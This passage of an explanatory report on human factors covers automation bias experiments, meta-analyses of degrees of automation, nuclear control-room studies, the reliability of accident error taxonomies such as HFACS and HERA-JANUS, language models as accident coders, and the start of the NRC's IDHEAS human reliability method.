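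The aid was right in either 60 or 80 percent of trials. Reliable advice of any kind made people faster. When the aid was right 80 percent of the time, its errors hurt accuracy more with all three kinds of decision automation than with information alone. At 60 percent, its errors hurt accuracy with both information alone and decision automation.

The difference between automating information and automating decisions appeared when the aid was more reliable. One likely explanation is that people had come to accept the more reliable aid's recommendations without looking at the distances. If so, the choice of which stage to automate would matter more as machines improve, but an experiment with 18 people and two levels of reliability can only suggest this. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who can't guarantee reliable decisions to give users the raw data and a way to inspect it.

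William Crocoll and Bruce Coury found a similar result in an earlier experiment, in 1990, in which volunteers identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Wrong recommendations from the automation hurt their performance more than wrong reports of what the aircraft was. A wrong report can still do serious harm, as it did on the Vincennes.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is undue reliance on a machine's advice. It can lead an operator to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, which is an error of omission, or to follow advice that other available information contradicts, which is an error of commission. Complacency can lead to either, since an operator who rarely checks a machine will rarely notice its mistakes.

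In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had eighty students perform a simplified flying task. All the students had gauges, which the experimenters told them were completely reliable, and half also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. On six occasions the computer failed to prompt, and the students who had it missed 41 percent of those events, compared with 3 percent for students with only the gauges. On six other occasions the computer gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 65 percent of the time.

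The gauges worked, so operators could have read the answer from them. By the definitions used for the pump, the computer's bad instruction was an input-channel fault, and not looking at the gauge was a failure of control. A remedy could address either problem.

Experienced professionals are susceptible too. In a related simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message that no other instrument supported. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. Such false memories make errors harder to diagnose from interviews, because a pilot who sincerely reports having cross-checked may be describing what he would normally do.

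Later experiments in Berlin recorded which readings people looked up before accepting an automated aid's diagnosis. Volunteers supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Some people who accepted it had not looked up all the readings that would have shown it was wrong. Others had seen the contradictory readings and discounted them. A few had looked at the right readings without taking them in.

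These are failures of control, decision and perception respectively, and all three lead to the same mistaken repair. More prompts to check would help only the first group. "Automation bias" therefore describes an outcome, and an investigator who records it as the cause has stopped too early. The Berlin researchers could distinguish the three failures because their simulator hid each reading until someone asked for it, so the log showed what each person had looked at, which few real systems record.

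### Pooling 18 experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. In their terms, a machine has a higher degree of automation if it takes over a later stage, does more of the work within a stage (a higher level), or both. They expected more automation to improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

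The original papers seldom reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by result, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to +1, and averaged the values across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
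|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and where it is heading. Onnasch and her colleagues also counted following a machine's wrong advice as a sign of lost situation awareness. Automation's benefit in routine work is clear, but its effects on workload and awareness are less clear. More automation lowered workload in six experiments, raised it in two and made no difference in four. Awareness fell in five, rose in two and did not change in four. Both average effects were of borderline statistical significance, even with a one-sided test for change in the expected direction.

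Six of the experiments compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also selected a response. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that people who still choose their own actions stay better informed, and advised keeping operators involved in decisions wherever a return to manual work would be a serious concern.

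The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin laboratory where two of the meta-analysis's authors worked. One was the life-support experiment, and the other used a similar task and included some sleep-deprived volunteers.

It also describes a different kind of failure from wrong advice. A breakdown counted only if the aid stopped altogether and people had to resume the task by hand, so the studies of icing and target selection did not contribute to the figure. When an aid stops, the failure is obvious, and the operator's difficulty is that he has lost practice or lost track of the task. Wrong advice is not obvious in this way, so the operator has to check the advice to catch the error. In the Berlin life-support experiment, the most automated aid left people worse at working by hand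 afterwards, but participants' tendency to accept a wrong diagnosis did not depend on how much the aid did for them.

For accident diagnosis, the meta-analysis supports a narrower conclusion than the model's prediction. Operators are likely to struggle when a machine that has been choosing the actions stops doing so. The claim that they are also worse at catching the machine's wrong advice rests mainly on individual experiments such as Sarter and Schroeder's, because the meta-analysis combined failures to catch wrong advice with other signs of lost awareness.

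### Nuclear crews and a stuck valve

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubted that the trade-off applied to trained operators in realistic work. In their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments had used anyone but students. Those four showed almost none of the expected drawbacks.

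This is a fair criticism of the meta-analysis, but the four studies are poor evidence against the trade-off. One had six participants and another had three in each condition, so they could easily have missed a real drawback. A third tested air traffic controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. They tended to do worse with the unreliable aid than without it, but the difference was not significant and so counted as zero. The fourth was the icing study, from which the meta-analysis recorded only the benefit in routine performance, although the pilots had also shown the kind of drawback that the four studies supposedly lacked.

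In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) also reported their own experiment with eight licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator. A computer helped the crews carry out written procedures. It had four settings, from fully manual to highly automated, and every crew worked with all four.

During a half-hour test of the pressure relief system, one relief valve stuck open, as had happened at Three Mile Island, and the crew needed to close a block valve. A further disturbance and then a reactor shutdown involved the same valve again. Some crews found the solution quickly, while others took longer or never found it.

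More automation did not make the crews slower or worse at dealing with the valve, and it did not change their workload. Their situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But the operators reported more trouble cooperating with the computer, and more difficulty staying in touch with the task, when the computer did more.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes three other nuclear studies with broadly the same outcome. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on how people coped with failures. The slides describe the participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, so it is unclear how well they represent a real crew. In another study, the automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power and called on the operators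 when something failed. The researchers screened the recordings for moments when a crew had lost track of what the plant was doing and found 17 probable cases, but a closer review did not find the expected loss of performance.

The remaining study raises doubts about the stages and levels themselves. Experts had labelled six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the labels by counting what the automatic devices did and for how long. Almost any labelling was possible, depending on the formula. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which function the machine performs. But in a working plant, dozens of devices each perform parts of several functions, so analysts may not agree on what the machine was doing when the operator erred.

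### What counts as a failure

Wickens and colleagues replied to the 2020 experiment with five objections. The most important is that the valve had failed, while the computer that helped with the procedures was still working. A better aid might well help a crew manage a fault in the plant, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives wrong advice, and the experiment tested neither.

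They also objected to how awareness was measured. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' opinions. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. At Three Mile Island, the crew knew that the relief valve mattered but wrongly believed it was shut. The objection seems right, at least for the kind of awareness operators need to catch an error in time.

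The other objections were that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to what the operators said. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios, which gave them a good chance of detecting a real effect, and again found no difference in response time or performance. The added data largely answer the objection about the number of crews but not the one about the valve, because they come from crews with a working aid and don't show what happens when the aid fails.

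In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly. In most experiments, the aid stops working or makes an error for no visible reason. In real accidents, the trouble often starts in a sensor or in the way systems work together, while the automation keeps working as designed. MCAS, for example, never failed by the narrow definition. Other researchers used the new scheme to classify 93 driving experiments and found that only two included a failure outside the narrow definition.

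This is a good argument for better experiments, and it fits the accidents in which a false reading led both the machine and its operator into error. But the nuclear experiment is still not a test of wrong advice, because the valve was a fault in the plant and the computer did not turn it into a false instruction in the way that MCAS did with the angle-of-attack reading.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens responded to the engineer David Kaber, who had questioned whether the four-stage model was useful to designers. Wickens argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions could meet some of Kaber's concerns. In slides for NASA in 2021, he reduced the four stages to two, "what's going on" and "what do we do?". He also held that designers can lessen the consequences of failure by making the machine's workings visible. The two-stage version keeps the distinction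 that the icing and targeting experiments support and drops those with less evidence.

*Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, by Li and colleagues, reports a test closer to the original claim. Thirty-six people moved a simulated robotic arm, of the kind astronauts use, with different stages of automated help, such as a display of the correct path or an autopilot that followed it. Later stages helped more when the automation was reliable and did more harm when it failed. The automation itself went wrong, as Wickens wanted, but the participants were not the experienced professionals Jamieson and Skraaning wanted. An experiment with expert crews and a procedure system that sometimes gives a wrong step would satisfy both sides.

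### Wrong advice from current AI systems

A chatbot can do the first three stages in one reply. When asked about a patient, it may pick out the important symptoms, name a disease and recommend a drug, all in the same confident prose. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that such systems often automate a person's decision when their designers meant only to support it. The person then becomes a passive supervisor, much like the operator in the Uber car. They did not test this argument in an experiment, but recent trials show that the risk of following wrong advice is real.

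Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how errors in AI advice affect doctors' diagnostic reasoning in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI, worked through six written cases and could consult advice from the chatbot GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the other doctors. Because the comparison group had good advice rather than none, the gap shows the effect of bad advice relative to good advice, but not how the doctors would have done alone.

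In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Emely Rosbach and colleagues had twenty-eight pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first unaided and then with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7 percent of cases it led them to abandon a sound first estimate for a wrong one. Asking for the first estimate before showing the AI's answer makes errors much easier to diagnose, because it records what the expert had perceived and decided before seeing the advice.

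Both results are consistent with the older finding that wrong advice can lead capable people to miss answers they could have reached themselves. Neither trial tested whether a wrong recommendation does more harm than wrong evidence. The AI supplied a diagnosis in one trial and an estimate in the other, both of which are analyses, and neither trial had a group that saw only the underlying evidence or a group that received only an instruction. Comparing the 12-point gap with the 7 percent can't settle the question, because they measure different things in different tasks.

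Sarter and Schroeder's design would transfer easily to doctors using AI. One group could see the test results that the AI flagged as important, a second its diagnosis, and a third its recommended treatment, while a fourth worked without the AI. The same hidden error would underlie all three outputs, so any difference between the first three groups would come from the stage that the AI automated.

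## Accident reports sorted by function, and whether analysts agree

Experimenters choose which function to automate and when the automation fails, but people who study real accidents have only the reports. Since the 1990s, they have sorted thousands of these reports into error taxonomies, fixed lists of categories that usually include perception, decision and action in some form. Fitts and Jones did much the same in 1947 with pilots' own accounts. Later researchers have also measured whether different analysts sort the same errors the same way, with mixed results.

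### What the sorting found

The US Navy and Marine Corps did not base their aviation accident records on any particular theory of human error. In *Human Factors Analysis of Postaccident Data*, Wiegmann and Shappell (1997) tried to fit the pilot errors recorded from 1977 to 1992 into three existing models of how people process information and make errors. Each model accommodated well over three-quarters of the errors. Errors in following procedures and in carrying out a response were the most common, followed by errors of judgment. But judgment errors were more often associated with major accidents than with minor ones, while the reverse was true of procedural errors.

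A safety office would therefore spend its money on procedures if it counted errors, but would focus more on judgment if it counted wrecked aircraft. Part of the difference may come from the investigations, though. Major accidents usually get longer inquiries, so investigators are more likely to find a poor decision made before take-off. When the only damage is a bent wing tip, they may stop at the missed checklist item.

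Debra Jones and Mica Endsley (1996) sorted errors of situation awareness in incident reports from NASA's confidential reporting scheme. They used Endsley's three levels, which are perceiving the relevant information, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Of the errors, 76 percent fell at the first level, 20 percent at the second and 3 percent at the third. Many people have taken this to mean that pilots mostly fail at perception, but the first level contained several different problems:

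| First-level problem | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| The information was not available | 13% |
| The information was hard to detect | 11% |
| The information was available, but the person did not monitor or observe it | 35% |
| The person misperceived the information | 9% |
| The person took in the information and then forgot it | 8% |

The first row consists of input-channel faults, and much of the second probably does too. Together the two rows make up nearly a third of the first-level errors. The third row could be perception errors or failures of control, depending on why the person was not looking. Only 9 percent of all the errors were plain misperceptions. Jones and Endsley reported these subdivisions, but a designer cannot tell from the 76 percent figure alone whether to repair the instruments or retrain the people reading them.

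### Three schemes and one incident

The most widely used taxonomy is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS, which Wiegmann and Shappell developed. It builds on Reason's view that an accident usually requires failures at several levels of an organisation. It has 19 categories in four tiers:

| Tier | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error, decision error, perceptual error, routine violation, exceptional violation |
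| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment; technological environment; adverse mental state; adverse physiological state; physical or mental limitations; communication, coordination and planning; fitness for duty |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violation |
| Organisational influences | Resource management, organisational climate, organisational process |

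A skill-based error is roughly a slip or a lapse, which happens during routine work with little conscious thought. A decision error is roughly a mistake, in which the plan itself is wrong. A violation is a deliberate breach of the rules, and it counts as routine if managers tolerate it.

TRACEr, which Steven Shorrock and Barry Kirwan developed for British air traffic control, covers the controller's thinking in more detail. The analyst first decides whether the error arose in perception, memory, decision-making or action, then names the form it took and the psychological mechanism behind it. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, built on this approach in its HERA scheme, and joint work with the US Federal Aviation Administration led to HERA-JANUS, which has more than 350 categories in seven groups. These also cover the controller's task, the information involved and the surrounding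 conditions.

Suppose a controller tells a pilot to descend to 23,000 feet. The pilot reads the instruction back as 22,000, clearly and over a good radio. The controller is expecting to hear 23,000, does not notice the difference, and the aircraft descends too close to another one. The controller's error might come out like this:

| Scheme | Likely coding |
|---|---|
| HFACS | Skill-based error, with communication, coordination and planning as a precondition |
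| TRACEr | Perception; failure to catch a wrong readback; expectation |
| HERA-JANUS | As in TRACEr, plus the radio task, the altitude as the information involved, and any conditions such as heavy traffic |

The controller missed correct, audible information, which is a perception error as this report has used the term. In HFACS, "perceptual error" covers only cases in which a person misinterprets degraded information, as in fog or darkness, so an analyst following its definitions would probably classify the missed readback as an attention failure. HFACS and TRACEr totals for "perception" are therefore not comparable, even if every analyst applies both schemes perfectly.

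If static had drowned out the altitude, the incident would involve an input-channel fault. HFACS classifies this under technological environment, which is a precondition rather than an unsafe act. An analyst can record both the static and the controller's error, but someone who later counts only unsafe acts will miss the static.

None of the three schemes has a category that matches control. In HFACS, an analyst could put the Uber operator's glances at the console under skill-based error because her attention lapsed, under adverse mental state because she was distracted, or under routine violation if she was watching television and her supervisors tolerated such behavior.

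### What 125 coders did with 95 statements

The largest test of HFACS is a doctoral study by Ergai (2013), *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. She recruited 125 safety professionals who had just finished a two-day HFACS course and gave each of them 95 one-sentence descriptions of accident causes, about five for each category. Most came from real accident reports. The participants worked alone and chose one category for each description.

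On average, two coders chose the same category for 69 percent of the statements and the same tier for 85 percent. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, and chance helps more when there are fewer categories to choose from. Ergai therefore also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

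An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two people who used all 19 categories equally often but at random would disagree on 18 statements out of 19, or 94.7 percent. Ergai's coders disagreed on 31.3 percent, so their alpha was 1 − 31.3/94.7, or 0.67. With only four tiers, random coders would disagree about 73 percent of the time, so the observed disagreement of 15.2 percent gives an alpha of 0.79. Allowing for chance narrows the gap in agreement between tiers and categories but does not eliminate it.

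Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, considered data reliable at an alpha of 0.8 or more and thought values down to 0.667 could support tentative conclusions. The result for categories only just meets the lower threshold.

The averages conceal large differences between statements:

| Statement, shortened | Most common category | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments failed to show that a vessel was drifting | Technological environment, 98% | Perceptual error, 2% |
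| An operator misread a gauge | Perceptual error, 72% | Skill-based error, 24% |
| A nurse misread a blood pressure monitor | Perceptual error, 65% | Skill-based error, 33% |
| Two identical monorail trains confused the operator | Perceptual error, 58% | Technological environment, 26% |
| A mechanic selected the wrong repair procedure | Decision error, 66% | Skill-based error, 31% |
| A ship's captain had no merchant licence | Supervisory violation, 22% | Exceptional violation, 22% |

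In the first two rows, coders hardly ever confused an input-channel fault with a perception error. This is encouraging, but the statements already specified whether the instrument had failed or been misread. In the pump example, someone has to test the gauge before writing either statement, and a report that says only "operator wrongly shut down a working pump" would probably be coded as a decision error. The monorail statement leaves the cause more open, and coders disagreed about it much as people might disagree about the pilots who misread their altimeters by 1,000 feet.

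Two weeks later, 59 of the coders sorted the same statements again. This shows how far they agreed with themselves:

| Category | Alpha between coders | Average alpha with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Physical environment | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Perceptual error | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Adverse mental state | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Technological environment | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Skill-based error | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Decision error | 0.46 | 0.57 |

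Decision error scored worst of all 19 categories on both measures. This is a problem for diagnosis by function, which often starts by asking whether an apparently bad decision really was one. Much of the trouble came from distinguishing decision errors from skill-based errors. The difference depends on how much conscious thought the person gave to the act, which one sentence about a mechanic and a hydraulic pump does not show and a full accident report might not show either.

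On average, the coders changed 22 percent of their answers between the two sessions. Two different coders disagreed on 31 percent, so a coder disagreed with himself about two-thirds as often as with another coder. Careless coders do not explain much of the disagreement, because alpha rose only from 0.67 to 0.68 when Ergai removed the five who agreed least with the others.

Some of the disagreement seems to be about where to stop tracing causes. One statement described a technical worker who lacked the skills for the job. Half the coders chose physical or mental limitations, but 16 percent chose resource management and 15 percent inadequate supervision. Ergai regards these minority answers as mistakes, because the coders traced the problem back to whoever had hired the worker instead of coding the literal statement. She is probably right under HFACS rules. But Rasmussen had pointed out that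 every cause has earlier causes, and it is sensible for a coder to ask how an unskilled worker got the job.

Low agreement among analysts affects totals less than it affects the diagnosis of a single accident. Suppose that 100 errors consist of 60 skill-based errors and 40 decision errors, and that analysts misclassify 10 percent of the skill-based errors and 20 percent of the decision errors, each as the other type. They will misplace 14 errors but report totals of 62 and 38, close to the true numbers. The mistakes do not always cancel out so well. If the true numbers were 90 and 10, the same analysts would report 83 and 17, making decision errors appear nearly twice as common as they are. Changing the analysts could also alter the totals and be mistaken for a change in how pilots behave.

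### Why other studies reached different results

Ergai's coders had an easier task than most investigators. Someone had already identified the causes and written each one in a sentence. Ergai had also tested these statements on students and rewritten the ones that confused them. In real work, an analyst first has to decide which parts of a long report describe a cause.

Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, came closer to those conditions. Air traffic controllers and human factors specialists taught themselves HFACS from a workbook, read 14 reports from military air traffic control and coded the findings. Agreement on categories was about equally low in both groups, so expertise in human factors apparently did not help. By Ergai's count only seven people took part, so the comparison between the groups is weak. Still, the low agreement matches an earlier study by Olsen and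 Shorrock of an Australian military version of HFACS. Ergai reports that 11 controllers who coded two incidents in that study agreed on 40 percent of the categories and 20 percent of the finer codes beneath them. When four controllers coded five reports again months later, they matched their own earlier categories less than half the time.

These studies differ from Ergai's in several ways, including the reports, the training and the version of the scheme, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. Ergai cites an earlier estimate that working from full reports lowers agreement by about 10 percent, which would explain only a small part of the gap.

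The US military's version of HFACS has 147 detailed codes below the categories. O'Connor (2008), in *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*, gave it to 123 naval aviators training as safety officers. After two hours of practice, each used it to code one of two real accidents as a graded assignment. They agreed well on which codes did not apply, but much less on which did. Across the two accidents, at least half the aviators selected the same code in 17 cases, but agreement did not reach the level O'Connor had set as acceptable in any of them.

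O'Connor used a strict formula that required nearly nine out of ten aviators to make the same choice. The most popular code fell just short at 88 percent, but several of the 17 were chosen by fewer than six in ten. The aviators also often disagreed with two psychologists who had coded the accidents as a reference. In one accident, the psychologists chose a code for misreading an instrument, but only about 16 percent of the aviators did. O'Connor thought the main problem was overlap between codes. For example, the definition of complacency mentions overconfidence, which has its own code.

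Percent agreement can make a long list of codes look reliable because it counts the codes that neither analyst selected. If two analysts each select ten of the 147 codes and have none in common, they still agree that the other 127 do not apply. Their agreement is 86 percent, even though they attribute the accident to completely different causes.

*Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement between analysts. Agreement tended to be higher when analysts had more training, samples were larger and the original scheme had been changed less. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter that the review had counted three military studies, including O'Connor's, as showing reliability, when their good overall scores came from agreement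 on codes that plainly did not apply. He added that eight of the 14 papers had not set out to study reliability, and that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents because the military version of the scheme was unreliable.

Shappell replied that the detailed codes are not part of HFACS, and that abandoning the whole scheme made little sense when the Air Force could have cut the number of codes. He is right that poor agreement on 147 codes does not prove poor agreement on 19 categories. Burnham's objection still applies to the three studies, because an average made up mostly of easy rejections is not evidence that either list works. Two of the review's three authors also created HFACS. They reported their criteria and the factors that lowered agreement, but a review by people with no stake in the scheme would be more persuasive.

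A small team of trained analysts can reach considerably higher agreement than O'Connor's aviators did. In *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care*, three trained analysts used HFACS to sort 1,137 disruptions that observers had recorded during the treatment of 65 injured patients, and their kappa was 0.68. Like alpha, kappa corrects for chance agreement, and the two were the same in Ergai's data. However, three people who work together may develop shared habits, which would raise their agreement without making the categories clearer to anyone else.

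### The HERA-JANUS figures

*Validation of the Human Error in ATM (HERA-JANUS) Technique* (Isaac, Lyons and colleagues, 2003) reports two tests Eurocontrol ran of its own scheme. In 2000, 27 people (incident investigators, human factors specialists and other air traffic experts) coded errors that the organisers had already picked out of real reports. In 2002, seven people with five days' training and experience of at least seven analyses each coded 20 errors from seven incidents.

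| What the analyst had to identify | Agreement, 2000 | Kappa, 2000 | Agreement, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of error, in detail | 59% | 0.21 | 81% |
| Function that failed ("error detail") | 69% | 0.30 | 74% |
| Form the failure took ("error mechanism") | 42% | 0.15 | 65% |
| Psychological cause ("information processing level") | 38% | 0.13 | 60% |

The second row comes closest to directly testing the claim that an investigator can tell which function failed. Its percentage and Ergai's 69 percent measure different things. Ergai counted the pairs of coders who agreed, while the Eurocontrol team counted the people who chose the most popular answer. If seven out of ten analysts choose perception and three choose memory, the Eurocontrol method gives 70 percent, but Ergai's gives 53 percent because only 24 of the 45 possible pairs agree. If chance alone would make a third of pairs agree, kappa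 is 0.30, the same as in the table. Ergai's published results give about 80 percent when counted by most popular answer, even though her coders had 19 categories to choose from.

Isaac and colleagues concluded that agreement was high, partly because statistical tests showed that every kappa was very unlikely to be due to chance. With enough data, though, even slight agreement will pass such a test, and their own report describes kappas of 0.40 or less as poor. For the second exercise they judged kappa unsuitable and gave only percentages. These were clearly better, which may be due to the extra training and practice, but the cases were also different. Without a correction for chance, it is hard to know how good 74 percent is.

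In both exercises, agreement fell as the analysts moved from what happened to why. Isaac and colleagues plausibly attribute this to incident reports often containing too little about the controller's thinking to support a detailed answer. An interviewer would have to ask the controller, soon after the incident, what he had expected to hear, because more training for the analysts would not supply the missing information.

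### Language models as coders

Analysts in Eurocontrol's second exercise took an average of an hour and 20 minutes to sort each incident, while a language model can read a report in seconds. In 2025, Arash Ahmadi, Sarah Sharif and Yaser Banad trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to assign HFACS categories to aviation accidents. After training, it gave exactly the reference set of categories for 18 percent of accidents, up from 4 percent, and its answers were at least partly right for 88 percent. Scores depend heavily on how a study defines a match, so it is important to check the definition before comparing studies. Current models are much more capable, so this model's score is a poor guide to what they could do.

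Deciding which answer is right is a more lasting difficulty. On Ergai's 95 statements, a machine that always gave the coders' most common answer to each would agree with a typical coder about 80 percent of the time, and no machine giving one fixed answer per statement could do better. A model that matched one expert more often than that might have learned that expert's habits. It would be fairer to have several experts code each report separately and check whether the model agrees with them as often as they agree with one another.

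Machines could be more consistent than people, because the same model with the same settings can be made to give the same answer every time. That would remove the 22 percent of answers that Ergai's coders changed. It would also make trends more reliable, since changes in the totals could no longer come from changes of staff. But a consistent model would also repeat its mistakes. If it classified every misread display as a perceptual error, it would do so in 10,000 reports, whereas some human coders would have noticed the display's role.

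A model also depends on what the investigator wrote down. If nobody tested the pump's gauge, the report will not mention that it was stuck, and the model cannot detect the fault. The model might be most useful for pointing out, while the gauge can still be tested, that the report does not establish whether it was working.

### Whether a category explains anything

Some critics object to HFACS for reasons that even perfect agreement between analysts would not resolve. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argued in 2001 that HFACS does not explain why an operator made an error. As Ergai summarises the objection, the scheme only moves the error from the operator to someone higher in the organisation. For example, if analysts trace a pilot's "decision error" to a supervisor's "planned inappropriate operation", they still have to explain what the supervisor did.

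Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the criticism in 2004 to terms such as complacency and loss of situation awareness, which they called folk models. They argued that these terms replace one label with another and are too vague to disprove. For example, an investigator might say that a crew failed to notice a mountain because they had lost situation awareness, but infer that loss from their failure to notice the mountain. In 2002, Dekker and David Woods had also argued against dividing work into stages and assigning each to a person or a machine, partly as a criticism of the four-stage model of automation.

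Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who had proposed that model, replied in 2008. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness, workload and trust separately from performance. For example, an experimenter can freeze a simulation and ask a pilot where the other aircraft are. The pilot's answers may be poor while the flight is still going well, and they can help predict trouble when the automation fails. A theory that makes such predictions can be shown to be wrong, so it is not a folk model in Dekker and Hollnagel's sense. The terms also lead to different remedies, since an overloaded pilot needs different help from one who trusts the autopilot too much.

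The reply is convincing for laboratory and simulator studies. In the Berlin experiments on automation bias, for example, researchers based each label on a log of what people had looked up, which is evidence other than the mistake itself. The criticism is stronger for accident files, because nobody could pause the flight to question the crew and the analyst may have little evidence besides the outcome.

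The camera in the Uber car showed where the operator was looking, so an analyst can say her attention was off the road without inferring it from the collision. No comparable record shows whether the Air France pilots heard the stall warning. A taxonomy gives each case a single code, which makes the two diagnoses look equally secure. Analysts could avoid this by recording the evidence for each code beside it and leaving the code blank when the only evidence is the error.

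## The US nuclear regulator's method for putting probabilities on each function

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely operators are to err in accidents that have never happened, whereas coding accident reports starts from errors they have already made. A nuclear regulator needs these estimates for a plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines equipment failures and human errors to estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor core.

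Several methods were in use by 2006, when the commissioners who head the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked for either a single method or guidance on when to use each one. In response, the staff developed IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) sets out the general framework. The NRC's 2022 manual, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, turns the framework into a procedure with tables of error rates.

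### Five functions

| IDHEAS function | What it covers | Closest function in PDAC |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing cues and gathering information | Perception |
| Understanding | Combining information with knowledge to make sense of the situation | Decision (what is going on) |
| Decision-making | Choosing a strategy, planning, weighing options | Decision (what to do) |
| Action execution | Carrying out the plan on the equipment | Action |
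| Coordination between teams | Separate teams working together, such as the control room and staff elsewhere in the plant | None |

Splitting Fass's "decision" in two is useful for a case like Three Mile Island, where the operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and then chose a response that fit their misunderstanding. Coordination applies only between separate teams, so a false report from one crew member to another in the same room counts under one of the other four functions. An analyst using IDHEAS on the Vincennes would probably treat the people in the combat information centre as one team, and so would not distinguish between the coordinator who misreported the altitude and the captain who believed him.

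IDHEAS has no function called control, so it avoids the difficulty of fitting control into Fass's sequence of steps. Checking is part of each function, and most of what disturbs attention appears among 20 "performance-influencing factors", conditions that make errors more likely. A strong distraction, for example, multiplies the error rate by 2.8 for detection and action but by only 1.15 for understanding.

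### From a task to a probability

Suppose that a relief valve sticks open in a plant with digital displays, and the crew has to close the block valve from a touchscreen. The scenario and its times are invented, but the error rates and weights come from the NRC's tables. The analyst works in eight steps:

1. Describe the accident and the operator action, including what counts as success.
2. Find the critical tasks, which are those the action cannot succeed without. The NRC advises using as few as possible, and here there is one, closing the block valve.
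3. Decide which functions the task needs. This one needs all except coordination.
4. Choose the factors that apply to each function.
5. Calculate a probability of failure for each function and combine them.
6. Calculate the chance of running out of time.
7. Combine the results of steps 5 and 6.
8. Examine the uncertainties and any dependence on other actions.

Three of the factors set a function's base error rate: how reliable and complete the information is (*I*), how familiar the situation is (*F*) and how complex the task is (*C*). Each has a table of probabilities, which the analyst combines:

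P(base) = 1 − (1 − P(*I*))(1 − P(*F*))(1 − P(*C*))

If none of the three makes the task harder, the analyst uses a minimum of 0.0001 for detection and action, and 0.001 for the other functions. The remaining 17 factors have weights. A weight *w* is the error rate with the condition present divided by the rate without it, and the weights modify the base rate like this:

P(function) = P(base) × [1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …] ÷ *Re*

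Two conditions that each triple the error rate alone therefore raise it fivefold together, not ninefold. *Re* is a credit for recovery and stays at 1 unless the crew has a specific opportunity to catch the error.

The choice of factors for the touchscreen draws on Xing and Chang's *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*. They point out that operators using on-screen controls lose the feedback of seeing and feeling a physical switch move, and that colleagues find it harder to check what they do. Digital systems can also reduce workload, so the overall effect depends on the task.

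| Function | Base rate | Conditions (weights) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
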